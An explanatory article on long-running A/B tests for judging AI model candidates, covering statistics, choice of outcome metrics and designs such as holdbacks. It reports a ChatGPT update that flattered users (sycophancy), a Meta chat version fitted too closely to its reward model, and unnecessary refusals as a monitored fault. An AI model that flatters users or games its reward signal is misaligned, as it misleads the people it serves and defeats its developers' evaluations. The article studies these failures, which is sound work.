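# Long-running A/B tests for judging AI model candidates against long-term objectives

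## What it means to test a model candidate over months

An A/B test randomly assigns a product's users to two or more versions of it and compares the outcomes. Companies that run chatbots, search engines and recommender systems use A/B tests to decide whether a model candidate, a trained model they are considering for release, should replace the current model. A/B tests have the same design as randomised controlled trials in medicine, except that users arrive on their own, software records the outcomes, and enrolling another thousand people costs almost nothing.

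Most of these tests end within a few weeks. Developers often have objectives for a new model that take longer to assess, such as whether people still find it useful after six months or whether using it has left them worse off. A long-running test tries to observe these long-term outcomes, or something close to them, by keeping people on their assigned versions for months. Much of the published evidence on such tests comes from search, advertising and recommendation rather than from chatbots. Research on language technology seldom studies how its systems affect real users. Reiter (2025) surveyed the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers, and found that perhaps 0.1% of the papers evaluate real-world impact.

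### One candidate, two arms

Suppose a company has a candidate to replace the model behind its chatbot. It splits 200,000 users at random into two groups, or arms. The control arm keeps the current model and the treatment arm gets the candidate. Thirty days after each user enters the test, the company checks whether that user has come back. The share of users who have come back is called 30-day retention, and it is 40.0% in the control arm and 40.4% in the treatment arm.

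Random assignment makes the two percentages comparable. If the company had let people choose the new model, the treatment arm would have filled up with enthusiasts, who come back more often whatever they are using. A random split makes the arms alike on average in everything, including traits that nobody has thought to measure. Companies usually randomize with a hash function, which turns each user's ID into a number that looks random. They might divide that number by 100 and use the remainder to assign the user to one of 100 buckets, some of which get the candidate. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes this procedure for the AI search of RedNote, a Chinese social platform, where each group received 10% of live traffic. The same ID always lands in the same bucket, so a user gets the same model on every visit, which matters more over three months than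 over three days. RedNote also ran all its versions over the same dates so that a holiday or a big news story would affect every group.

The company wants to measure the treatment effect. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2023) defines its average as the difference between the mean outcome if everyone got the treatment and the mean outcome if everyone got the control. If Yᵢ(1) is what user i would do with the candidate and Yᵢ(0) is what the same user would do with the current model, this average is the mean of Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) over all users. Nobody can observe both terms for one person, so the experimenter subtracts the control arm's mean from the treatment arm's, which here gives 40.4 − 40.0 = 0.4 percentage points. Companies often divide this difference by the control figure and report a relative change, or lift, which is 1% here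 and is easy to confuse with the absolute difference.

A different random split of the same people would have given a slightly different estimate. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from split to split. For a difference between two shares, it is √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1−p₀)/n₀), where p is the share of users in an arm who came back and n is the number of users in that arm. With 100,000 users per arm, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, so it runs from −0.03 to +0.83 points. Because this interval includes zero, the result is not statistically significant. The data are consistent with the candidate having no effect, but also with a benefit twice as large as the estimate.

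The "95%" describes the method. If the company could repeat the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals it computed would contain the true effect. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that a high proportion of respondents overstate the certainty that a given interval contains the true value. Some teams report a number closer to what a manager wants to know. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a system for improving a chatbot's prompts, gives the probability that a candidate's true retention exceeds the control's. In the running example, with no prior information about either model, that probability would be about 97%, even though the same data gives a result that is "not significant".

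Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the candidate truly adds 0.4 points, a test with 100,000 users per arm will reach significance only about 45% of the time. With 400,000 per arm, the standard error halves to 0.11 points, the interval around the same estimate narrows to between 0.19 and 0.61, and power rises to about 95%. A null result from the smaller test would therefore be weak evidence that the candidate has no effect. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's report on a model that suggests code edits, notes that a lack of significance in its own experiments does not establish that candidate and control are equivalent.

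Low power is a practical problem even at very large companies. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed models for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In small pre-launch tests of three early versions, some of the confidence intervals included zero. The team was encouraged that all three versions showed gains, but this is weak evidence, since three candidates with no effect would all show gains on a given metric about one time in eight. The example's effect of 0.4 points may also be unrealistically large. *SERM* (2026), on a model that judges the relevance of search results, reports a 0.0359% gain in 14-day retention, with a p-value of 0.0278, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3 times in 100. That gain is less than a tenth of the effect in the example, whether the figure is read as percentage points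 or as lift.

### What comes before the test

A model candidate usually goes through several evaluations before real users see it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published days after the company withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, describes this process. OpenAI first runs offline evaluations on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. Internal experts then talk to the model to catch problems that the automated scores miss, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a release. At the time, they dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users, along with answers in high-stakes situations such as questions about suicide. The company runs an A/B test on a small number of users only when it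 believes the candidate is a likely improvement. It then looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. OpenAI did not state how long this test lasts.

Microsoft follows a similar sequence for GitHub Copilot. The team takes a snapshot of the model every 100 training steps and screens each one on 19 hand-picked cases. The promising snapshots go on to four larger benchmarks, and colleagues and human raters then evaluate the best of those. A few reach an A/B test. The differences that remain by then should be small, since anything much worse has probably dropped out, and small differences take many users to detect.

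OpenAI has since added a further check. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, deleting the old model's reply and having the candidate write a new one. OpenAI used this method to forecast how often 20 kinds of undesired behaviour would occur after release, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For behaviours that became much more or much less common with a release, the forecasts were substantially better than estimates from the deliberately difficult prompts that OpenAI also uses in launch decisions. But the method regenerates a single reply, and the person in the recorded conversation cannot respond to it. Finding out how people respond, and whether they come to rely on the new model or drift away from it over the following weeks, requires giving the candidate to live users and tracking them over that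 time.

A good A/B result is not enough to justify launching a candidate either. Microsoft's team accepts a candidate when it achieves its intended improvement without a significant decline in guardrail metrics, but holds it back if the intervals are too wide to rule out harm or if internal testers object. OpenAI promised in 2025 that concerns about behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, could block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to add a trial phase for volunteers before some releases.

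### How long tests last

Three of the teams mentioned so far state how long their tests of language models ran, and none of those tests was long enough to measure 30-day retention. *SAGE* reports tests of about 48 hours, enough to see whether people returned the next day. Microsoft's lasted between 5 and 14 days, and Meta's lasted 7. Longer tests are hard to fit between releases. If the company in the running example enrols users for two weeks and then waits 30 days for the last of them, it needs 44 days to get one complete retention figure. Meta deployed eight versions of its chat model between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month, so a three-month test of one version would still have been running when its successors arrived.

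The fullest account of industry practice is *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. The organisers drafted propositions from public evidence and their own experience, the group debated and revised them for eight hours, and participants helped refine the text afterwards. The group considered how to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later. Sigerson and colleagues note that a similar problem may exist for chatbots, where the change is to the language model or its instructions.

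The participants agreed that experiments typically last from 3 days to 3 months. The right length depends on how often people use the product. A social media platform may need less than a week, whereas a travel site has to wait for people to book trips. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less, according to *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (2019), which came out of an earlier meeting of 13 organisations.

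Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that have run tests of three months or more on a single feature. Four of these cases are public, and workshop participants reported the other three. Google Search studied how people learn to notice or ignore advertisements. Facebook tested notifications for more than a year, and Pinterest did the same with badges. Airbnb's tests of pricing algorithms typically take four months. None of the four public cases involves a chatbot. Together, the seven cases are good evidence that long tests are feasible but weak evidence of how common they are, since a platform with over 10 million monthly users runs at least 10,000 experiments a year.

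The workshop participants agreed unanimously that platforms care most about outcomes they track by the quarter or the year, and that ordinary experiments can't feasibly run long enough to observe them. The dominant practice is to run a short test and extrapolate. The workshop's findings are the considered opinions of practitioners, which are worth more than most outside commentary but are not a survey of the industry. The participants were also discussing business outcomes. A developer who wants to know whether users are better off has to wait at least as long, and has to work out what to record in the meantime.

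### What a long test has to settle

If the chatbot company has 400,000 users per arm and measures a gain of 0.4 points after 30 days, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.61, it has good evidence that the candidate brings more people back within a month. To conclude that the candidate serves its long-term objective, the company also has to know whether the outcome is a good proxy for that objective, whether the effect lasts, and whether the estimate is precise enough to act on.

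People return to a chatbot because it helped them, but also because it flattered them or left the job unfinished. Search engines have long had a similar problem. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* describes a search engine that shows worse results. People search more at first because they haven't found what they wanted, but more of them eventually stop using it. A company that counted searches for only a few weeks would mistake the worse results for an improvement.

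Even a well-chosen outcome is measured at a particular moment, and the treatment effect may change afterward. Larsen and colleagues argue for treating the effect as a function of time, τ(t), rather than a constant. Users may rush to try a new model and then tire of it, or dislike it at first and then adjust, so the 0.4 points at day 30 could later shrink to zero or grow. Sigerson and colleagues define the long-run effect as the effect on the population of users after some longer period, and the short-run effect as the effect on the people enrolled in the experiment. The company therefore also has to ask whether the users in its test resemble the ones it will have next year.

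The precision a test needs depends on the decision. If the candidate costs no more to run than the current model, an interval entirely above zero may be precise enough. If the candidate is more expensive and pays for itself only when retention rises by at least 0.3 points, an interval from 0.19 to 0.61 is statistically significant but doesn't show whether the candidate would pay for itself.

These demands conflict. Running the test for six months would show more of how the effect develops, but a long test can lose track of its participants, and those who remain may be a biased sample. Larsen and colleagues advise against extending an experiment simply to gain statistical power, and devote most of their discussion of long-term effects to alternatives. Three years later, Sigerson and colleagues reviewed the alternatives and concluded that there is "simply no substitute for a well-run long-term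 experiment". The two positions are closer than they sound, because the second applies only to experiments that are well run. Larsen and colleagues' clearest example of the problem is websites that recognise people by browser cookies, which users delete. A chatbot whose users sign in to an account is less exposed to that failure.

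## Choosing an outcome that stands for the long-term objective

Before a company starts a long test, it has to choose the measure it will use to judge the result, called the overall evaluation criterion. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, define it as a quantitative measure of the experiment's objective. It can be a single metric, such as revenue per user, or a weighted combination of several. Choosing it in advance also keeps a team from basing its decision on whichever metric happened to improve. A team that checks 40 unrelated metrics at the usual 5% threshold will find about two significant changes even if the candidate has no effect.

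A change can raise the chosen number while making the product worse. Kohavi and colleagues, who ran experiments at Microsoft, warn against any criterion that a team can easily improve by doing something clearly wrong for the business. They recommend starting from lifetime value, a customer's worth to the company over the whole relationship. No test runs for a customer's lifetime, so the company needs a metric that moves in the same direction as lifetime value and can be measured within weeks or months.

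### Bing's monthly queries

Microsoft saw how hard this choice is when a bug in an experiment on Bing, its search engine, gave some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Two of the executives' main long-term goals for Bing were its share of all search queries and its revenue per search, so a team using the nearest available metrics would have judged the bug an improvement and launched it. Users searched more because they hadn't found what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ads had become more useful relative to the search results.

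To find a better criterion, they split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Users per month can't serve as a criterion, because the experiment's design fixes the number of people in each arm. Queries per session falls when people find their answers faster, but also when they give up, so a lower figure is good only if people complete their tasks. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if satisfied people come back more often. Bing made it a key component of its criterion.

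A hypothetical example shows why the split matters. Suppose users average 10 sessions a month with 2 queries per session, or 20 queries a month. A worse ranking algorithm cuts sessions to 9.8 but raises queries per session to 2.25. Total queries rise about 10%, to 22.05, while sessions per user fall 2%.

Kohavi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a better experience will eventually bring in more users, which this kind of experiment can't measure. They would also have preferred to count completed tasks rather than sessions, but had no good way to identify a task. Sessions are a reasonable substitute in search because people mostly use a search engine to get something done elsewhere. Many people use chatbots that way too, but some come for the conversation itself, and a model can give them reasons to return that have little to do with whether it helps them.

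### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reconstructed the decision as part of a project that interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many versions of the update and ran A/B tests on the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Employees came to call the standout version HH. Four of them said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. By that time, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

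Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy, the tendency of a model to seek approval at the expense of everything else. OpenAI gave a milder account, saying that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off but that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, the company had warnings before the launch and went ahead because the test results were good.

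OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about the chatbot's flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

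The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had looked beneficial individually. One change rewarded the model during training for responses that earned a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. GPT-4o's success already owed much to user preferences. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had trained the model on people's choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Prerelease versions that relied heavily on such signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. If a company trains a model to win users' approval and then judges it by their approval, a good result mostly confirms that the training worked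 and can't show whether the responses users approve of are also useful.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Days later, in a second statement, it promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, improve its A/B experiments, give more weight to hands-on testing and let behavioural concerns block a launch. OpenAI did not specify in either statement how it would measure long-term satisfaction, or over what period.

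### Whether a longer test would have caught it

Most of the available evidence suggests that testing HH for more weeks with the same metrics would not have been enough to expose the problem. OpenAI's initial diagnosis suggests that a longer test would have helped, since it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Flattery can become tiresome, and someone who acts on bad advice may trust the model less a month later. OpenAI has not published week-by-week results for HH, so nobody outside the company can rule out that a longer test would have exposed the problem.

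People were already more likely to return daily to HH. A longer run would have changed the decision only if this advantage had disappeared or reversed. The backlash isn't evidence that it would have, because it came within two days and from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as the company's most vocal users. These users objected to how the model behaved, which the test had not measured.

The control arm was a problem too. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this included GG. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If a candidate and the current model flatter users equally, an A/B test will show no effect of flattery on any outcome, however long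 it runs.

Later usage figures also give little reason to think that time alone would have helped. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of 5% more daily active users by year's end. This wasn't a randomised comparison, and Turley also described unprecedented competitive pressure, so the model may not have been the cause. When OpenAI was about to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some described an emotional bond with it. These users were unusually attached, so we can infer little about the average user from them, but they show that loyalty to a model can last a long time among the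 people a developer might worry about.

Rare harm is also hard to detect from average retention. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that in a test with 400,000 users per arm, a candidate doubled this share to 0.14%, affecting an extra 280 people. If all of them stopped using the chatbot, 30-day retention would fall by at most 0.07 percentage points, less than the standard error of 0.11 points for a test of this size. If they came back every day instead, as many of the people in the New York Times's cases did, retention would go up. A company that counted the cases directly would find 560 in the candidate's arm and 280 in the other, a difference of almost ten standard errors. Even a 25% increase, from 280 to 350, would be statistically significant about 80% of the time. These calculations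 assume that the company can identify cases reliably, which is difficult. If it can, counting cases could reveal an increase within weeks that might not be detectable from retention even after a year.

### Engagement as the goal

Meta's work on social chat, which Nie and colleagues describe, shows what happens when a company makes engagement itself the objective. The team uses two metrics, breadth and depth. For breadth, it divides the test into periods and sets Yᵢ,d to 1 if user i engages in period d and to 0 otherwise. With n users in an arm and D periods in the test,

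breadth = (1/n) Σᵢ [(1/D) Σ_d Yᵢ,d]

If each period is a day, someone who chats on two days out of seven contributes 2/7, and breadth is the average share of days on which people used the product. For depth, the team takes Sᵢ, a measure of user i's total engagement over the whole test, and averages it over those who engaged at all:

depth = Σᵢ Sᵢ / (number of users with Sᵢ > 0)

Nie and colleagues don't specify the unit of Sᵢ, which could be messages or minutes. Depth leaves out people who didn't engage, so a candidate can raise it by driving away light users, even if no one else becomes more engaged. Meta reports both metrics as lift over the control arm.

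Meta typically gave about 10% of traffic to each arm and measured the results over 7 days. Of the eight versions it deployed after the public launch, seven had positive lifts in both breadth and depth. V14's lifts were 8.8% in breadth and 11.2% in depth, and V11's were 4.47% and 18.2%. The exception was V12, with a 0.05% lift in breadth and a 2.9% drop in depth.

V12 shows the kind of problem a live test can catch. Meta trains its chat models using reward models, which predict which of two replies people will prefer. On conversations from real users, one reward model rated V12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that V12 was fitted too closely to the reward model and did not serve real users better. They now treat a win rate above 65%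 as a warning sign. Although the live test lasted only seven days, it measured what people did, which was closer to the team's goal than a prediction of what they would prefer.

But a team that makes engagement its final criterion has no other measure to check it against. Nie and colleagues are aware of the risk of flattery. They found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where compliments and friendly goodbyes are common, and often skip the rating when the model asks a useful clarifying question. So they don't train directly on predicted thumbs-up ratings, and use them only as an additional score when selecting training examples. But the characteristics they list for monitoring replies, such as emoji use, preachiness and unnecessary refusals, don't include sycophancy. They count a rise in the share of replies with positive sentiment, from about 45% to 60% over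 the 15 versions, as an improvement. It may be one, but the rise could also come from more flattering replies, and higher engagement wouldn't show which had happened.

Engagement with the whole product grew strongly over the nine months after launch, though Nie and colleagues acknowledge that model updates don't account for all of this growth. Seven-day comparisons between successive versions can't measure the updates' share, because effects may fade or build up after each test ends.

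### Retention behind safety gates

Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, also selects for return visits but screens candidates first. Each candidate is a new version of the chatbot's instructions, and the underlying model stays the same. *SAGE* describes a repeating cycle in which AI agents study recent conversations and propose new instructions, and clinical experts review the proposals. Up to three candidates then go into an A/B test of about 48 hours. Slingshot excludes any candidate that does worse than the current version on automated checks for safety violations or sycophancy. It then promotes the remaining candidate with the largest gain in next-day retention, or keeps the current version if none has a gain.

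In the fourth cycle, Slingshot used its sycophancy check to exclude a candidate that would have passed on retention and safety alone. The candidate, designed to shorten conversations, had an acceptable retention result and safety violations in 0.010% of messages, a lower rate than the control's 0.018%. But 13.78% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.72% in the control arm. OpenAI's release process had no equivalent sycophancy check in April 2025.

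Selecting for retention doesn't always mean selecting for flattery. The winner of Slingshot's fifth cycle, labeled "Honest over agreeable", raised next-day retention by a relative 5.12%, with a 98% probability of being better than the version it replaced. It was one of only two winners with strong evidence from their own test. This is a single result on next-day retention from one product, but it counts against the view that honesty necessarily drives users away.

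Seven of the eight cycles produced a winner, and compounding their measured gains gives a total increase of 29.4% in next-day retention. This is too high because of the winner's curse, the tendency for the largest of several noisy estimates to be inflated by chance. Slingshot's team corrected for this by pulling each winner's estimate towards the average of all 19 candidates, the noisiest estimates furthest. The corrected total is 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%.

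Slingshot's chain of two-day tests doesn't amount to a long-term test, because it can't compare people who used the improved chatbot for months with people who used the original for as long. Slingshot kept no group of users on the original instructions, since its policy forbids leaving people on a version it strongly believes is worse.

Slingshot's team gives three reasons for using retention rather than a clinical measure. First, the software records retention automatically, whereas questionnaires burden users and many people drop out before completing them. Second, Ash's more engaged users show greater improvement on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. Third, a chatbot can't help people who don't return. The second reason is the weakest, because people who are getting better may be more likely to keep using the app. Even if using the app does help, a candidate could increase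 use in ways that don't benefit users. The team calls retention a convenient proxy and accepts that the outcomes it ultimately cares about develop too slowly to test for every change.

### Ratings, task success, surveys and harm counts

Ratings are quick to collect and refer to a specific response, which makes them useful for finding faults. They are less suitable as a long-term outcome because people usually rate advice before they know how it turned out, so a confident wrong answer can score as well as a correct one.

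Task success is closer to what most people want from an assistant. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. A company that followed this rule would not repeat Bing's mistake of rewarding extra searches. But tasks are even harder to identify in a chatbot than in a search engine. Some conversations have no obvious endpoint, such as those about whether to end a relationship, where OpenAI thinks ChatGPT should help people reason rather than give them an answer. In others, success happens weeks later, where the company can't observe it. Another model could judge from the transcripts whether each task succeeded, but a transcript in which a user happily accepts bad advice looks much like one in which the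 advice was good.

A company can survey people directly, and can delay the survey until they have seen the consequences, but getting enough answers is difficult. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-question survey on the short-video platform Kuaishou that asks whether people are satisfied with the video they are watching. To avoid annoying people, the platform shows the survey on only about 0.5% of views. Fewer than 2% of those shown it respond, so the platform gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. On average, people engage more with videos they call satisfying, which suggests that the survey measures something real, although it asks about an immediate experience and not a lasting benefit.

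If a chatbot company surveyed all 400,000 users in each arm after 30 days and 2% replied, it would have 8,000 answers per arm. For a question that about half of people answer positively, the standard error of the difference would be 0.79 percentage points, seven times the standard error for retention in the same test. The survey could detect a large change in how people feel about the product but would miss most of the small differences between successive models. Those who reply may also differ from other users, especially if people who gave up on the chatbot ignore the survey. Survey-based trials with recruited participants can follow people more closely, but their samples are much smaller.

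Harm counts are limited in a different way, because they include only harms that somebody thought of beforehand. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it did not see how widespread disturbing conversations were. Counts based on conversations also miss harms that people never mention to the chatbot, such as seeing less of their friends. Harm counts work best as a limit that a candidate must not exceed. A company that used them as its only criterion would favour a model that refuses to discuss anything difficult.

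### The case for retention

Developers continue to rely on retention despite its failure in April 2025. That August, OpenAI wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) pledged that the company does not optimise for time spent in the product. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, gave a "cynic's take" on this pledge, in which OpenAI would optimise first for retention, then for conversion and revenue per user. The company's leaders hardly dispute the part about retention. In *ChatGPT* (2026), an episode of the technology podcast BG2Pod, the host asked Turley to divide 100 points among the metrics on his dashboard, and he said he would put them all on long-term retention. He judges durable value by whether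 enough people come back after three months. He also said that the true measure of success is whether ChatGPT helps people do what they came to do, and that no single metric can capture this.

Three-month retention is a better outcome than the next-day retention that Slingshot uses or the daily return that favoured HH. Over three months, the appeal of a new personality can wear off, some bad advice can cause trouble, and people can try a competitor. Turley also argues that people need several months to work out which parts of their lives they can hand over to ChatGPT. According to third-party data cited by the podcast's host, many who stop using it return later. If Turley is right, a short test could undervalue a model whose benefits take time to discover. Retention can also be measured for every user, most of whom never rate a response or answer a survey.

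The main argument against retention is that a company can't tell from a return visit why someone came back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day as their mental health deteriorated. They also report that in research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use causes harm, since loneliness or distress may lead people to use a chatbot more, but a company still can't treat more use as evidence of well-being. Retention can also understate a model's value, because people may have less reason to return once the model has completely solved their problem.

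A company that releases a new model every month will probably test next-day or weekly return instead of three-month return, and hope that the short-term figure predicts the long-term one. A short-term measurement used this way is called a statistical surrogate. The company is then assuming that early return predicts three-month return and that three-month return reflects actual benefit, and both assumptions are uncertain. It can test the first by eventually observing who came back, but it can't test the second with retention data alone.

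Retention is therefore most defensible as one part of a criterion that the company writes down before the test. The company could set limits on sycophancy and known harms, reject any candidate that exceeds them, and choose among the rest by three-month retention. It could also survey a random sample of people in each arm, including those who have left, about whether they are glad they used the product. Slingshot's rule is a short-term version of this without the survey. The limits on sycophancy should be absolute as well as relative to the current model, or a company could keep replacing one flattering model with another that is no worse. Such a rule would probably have stopped HH before launch, whereas three-month retention alone might well have approved it. Neither would catch a problem that nobody had thought to measure, so even a company with much better metrics has reason to let testers'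 doubts block a launch, as OpenAI has promised to do.

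## Experimental designs that isolate long-term effects

Once a company has chosen an outcome, it needs a test that can separate slow changes in people's behaviour from everything else that happens over the same months. Companies have published four designs for such tests. The examples come from search, advertising, social feeds and audio streaming, so how well the designs would work for chatbots is largely a matter of inference.

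### Immediate and learned effects

A new model can change what people do from the first day because its replies are different. Over the following weeks, people can also change their habits because of their experience with the model, which is called user learning. For example, they may trust it with harder tasks or stop using it for some questions.

Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, a paper from Microsoft, separate the two in a simple equation. In slightly adapted notation, the expected outcome for a user in period t is

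μ = α + β(t) + [τ₀ + δ(s)] × I

Here α is a baseline and β(t) covers anything that affects everyone in period t, such as a holiday. I is 1 for users of the candidate and 0 for everyone else. The immediate effect is τ₀, and δ(s) is the learned effect after s periods of using the candidate, with δ(0) = 0. The total effect is τ₀ + δ(s).

Suppose a company counts the messages each user sends per day, with a zero for anyone who stays away. On one day in the third month of a test, control users send 10.0 messages on average, users who are new to the candidate send 10.6, and users who have had it since the start send 10.2. Then:

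- immediate effect: τ₀ = 10.6 − 10.0 = +0.6
- learned effect: δ = 10.2 − 10.6 = −0.4
- total effect: τ₀ + δ = 10.2 − 10.0 = +0.2

A two-day test would show an effect of about +0.6, three times the effect that remains after three months. The total effect matters most for the launch decision. The learned effect helps the company judge how far to trust its short tests and whether the total is likely to keep changing. It doesn't explain why people changed their behavior, and as with Bing's queries, fewer messages can be a good or bad sign.

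### Fixed assignment for months

The simplest design keeps each user on the same version throughout a long test. Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025) describes a test that kept its groups fixed for 78 days so that Google could examine the effect of prolonged exposure as well as the immediate effect. *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, Gwern's review of research on how advertising drives people away, lists a much longer randomised test of audio ads on the music service Pandora, which ran from June 2014 to April 2016 and covered 34 million listeners.

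A fixed test measures the total effect at each date. To get the learned effect from it, an analyst can compare the gap between the arms at the end with the gap at the beginning. This method is called difference-in-differences. If T and C are the average outcomes in the treatment and control arms, and the test lasts 12 weeks, the estimate is

δ̂ = (T₁₂ − C₁₂) − (T₁ − C₁)

With a gap of 0.6 messages in week 1 and 0.2 in week 12, the estimate is −0.4. The subtraction removes anything that affects both arms equally, but it can't remove a change in the immediate effect. Suppose the candidate is better mainly at helping with homework, and the test runs from May to July. When schools close, its advantage could shrink from 0.6 to 0.2 even if users had learned nothing about the candidate, and the estimate would still be −0.4.

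Google's search-advertising team ruled the method out because of this problem. The team wanted to measure how people learn to ignore ads (ads blindness) or pay attention to them (ads sightedness). In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain that these learned effects were often much smaller than the immediate ones, so even a slight seasonal shift in the immediate effect could hide them. They found it "basically impossible" to correct for such shifts with a statistical model, because too many factors could be responsible and it was hard to predict which would interact with a given treatment. Even a model that handled all this would have relied too heavily on assumptions to justify important business decisions.

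Sadeghi and colleagues are more optimistic about difference-in-differences. They use it in many Microsoft experiments and say that seasonal interactions are rarely large enough to cause serious bias. Their method also needs no change to the experimentation system. Both teams may be right about their own products, since a seasonal shift that would hide a small learned effect might barely matter for a large one. A company comparing two successive chatbot models should probably expect small effects, which favours Google's view.

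### A holdback after release

A company can also release the candidate but keep a small random group of users on the old model. This holdback lets the company keep measuring after the release decision, when there is no longer pressure to finish the test. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), from Google Research, describes why teams that build language models need a comparison like this. Engagement often rises after a release, but marketing, media coverage and seasonal demand arrive at the same time, so the team can't tell how much of the rise is due to the model. People in the holdback are exposed to the same influences, so comparing them with everyone else should remove most of these effects.

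A small holdback can still give a fairly precise estimate because it is compared with a much larger group. If a chatbot has 10 million users, holds back 1% of them, and has 30-day retention of about 40%, the standard error of the difference in retention is 0.16 percentage points. In the earlier test with two arms of 100,000, it was 0.22 points, even though the same number of users went without the candidate.

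A holdback alone measures only the total effect of a change. Google also measured users' learning by combining a holdback with a gradual release. According to a passage from the search-ads research that Gwern quotes, Google extended a reduction in mobile ads to another 10% of traffic each week for ten weeks. Each group immediately clicked on a larger share of the ads it saw than the holdback did, and the share then kept rising. On any given date, the groups had been exposed to the change for different lengths of time, so the differences between them measured learning. Many companies already release models gradually and could make the same comparison with little extra work if they chose at random which users get the new model first.

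The main drawback of a holdback is that the people in it miss an improvement for as long as the comparison lasts, which is why Slingshot doesn't use one. The company also has to keep the old model running.

### Nine years without ads

Facebook has kept a holdback since 2013. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. When someone joins, Facebook hashes the new user ID to assign them to a group, and 0.5% of users go into one that sees no ads in the main feed. People stay in their group for as long as they use Facebook, and new members keep entering both groups. According to a slide presentation by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, users in the group without ads don't know they are in an experiment.

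In spring 2022 the researchers surveyed 53,083 users in 13 countries. They offered each person a random amount between $5 and $100 to deactivate Facebook for a month, and said that some of those who accepted would be paid. They used the answers to estimate the amount at which half of users would refuse, which was $31.95 for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them. The difference of about 90 cents isn't statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from ads lowering the value of Facebook by $3.06 to ads raising it by $1.25. The study would probably have detected an effect larger than about 10% of Facebook's value to users.

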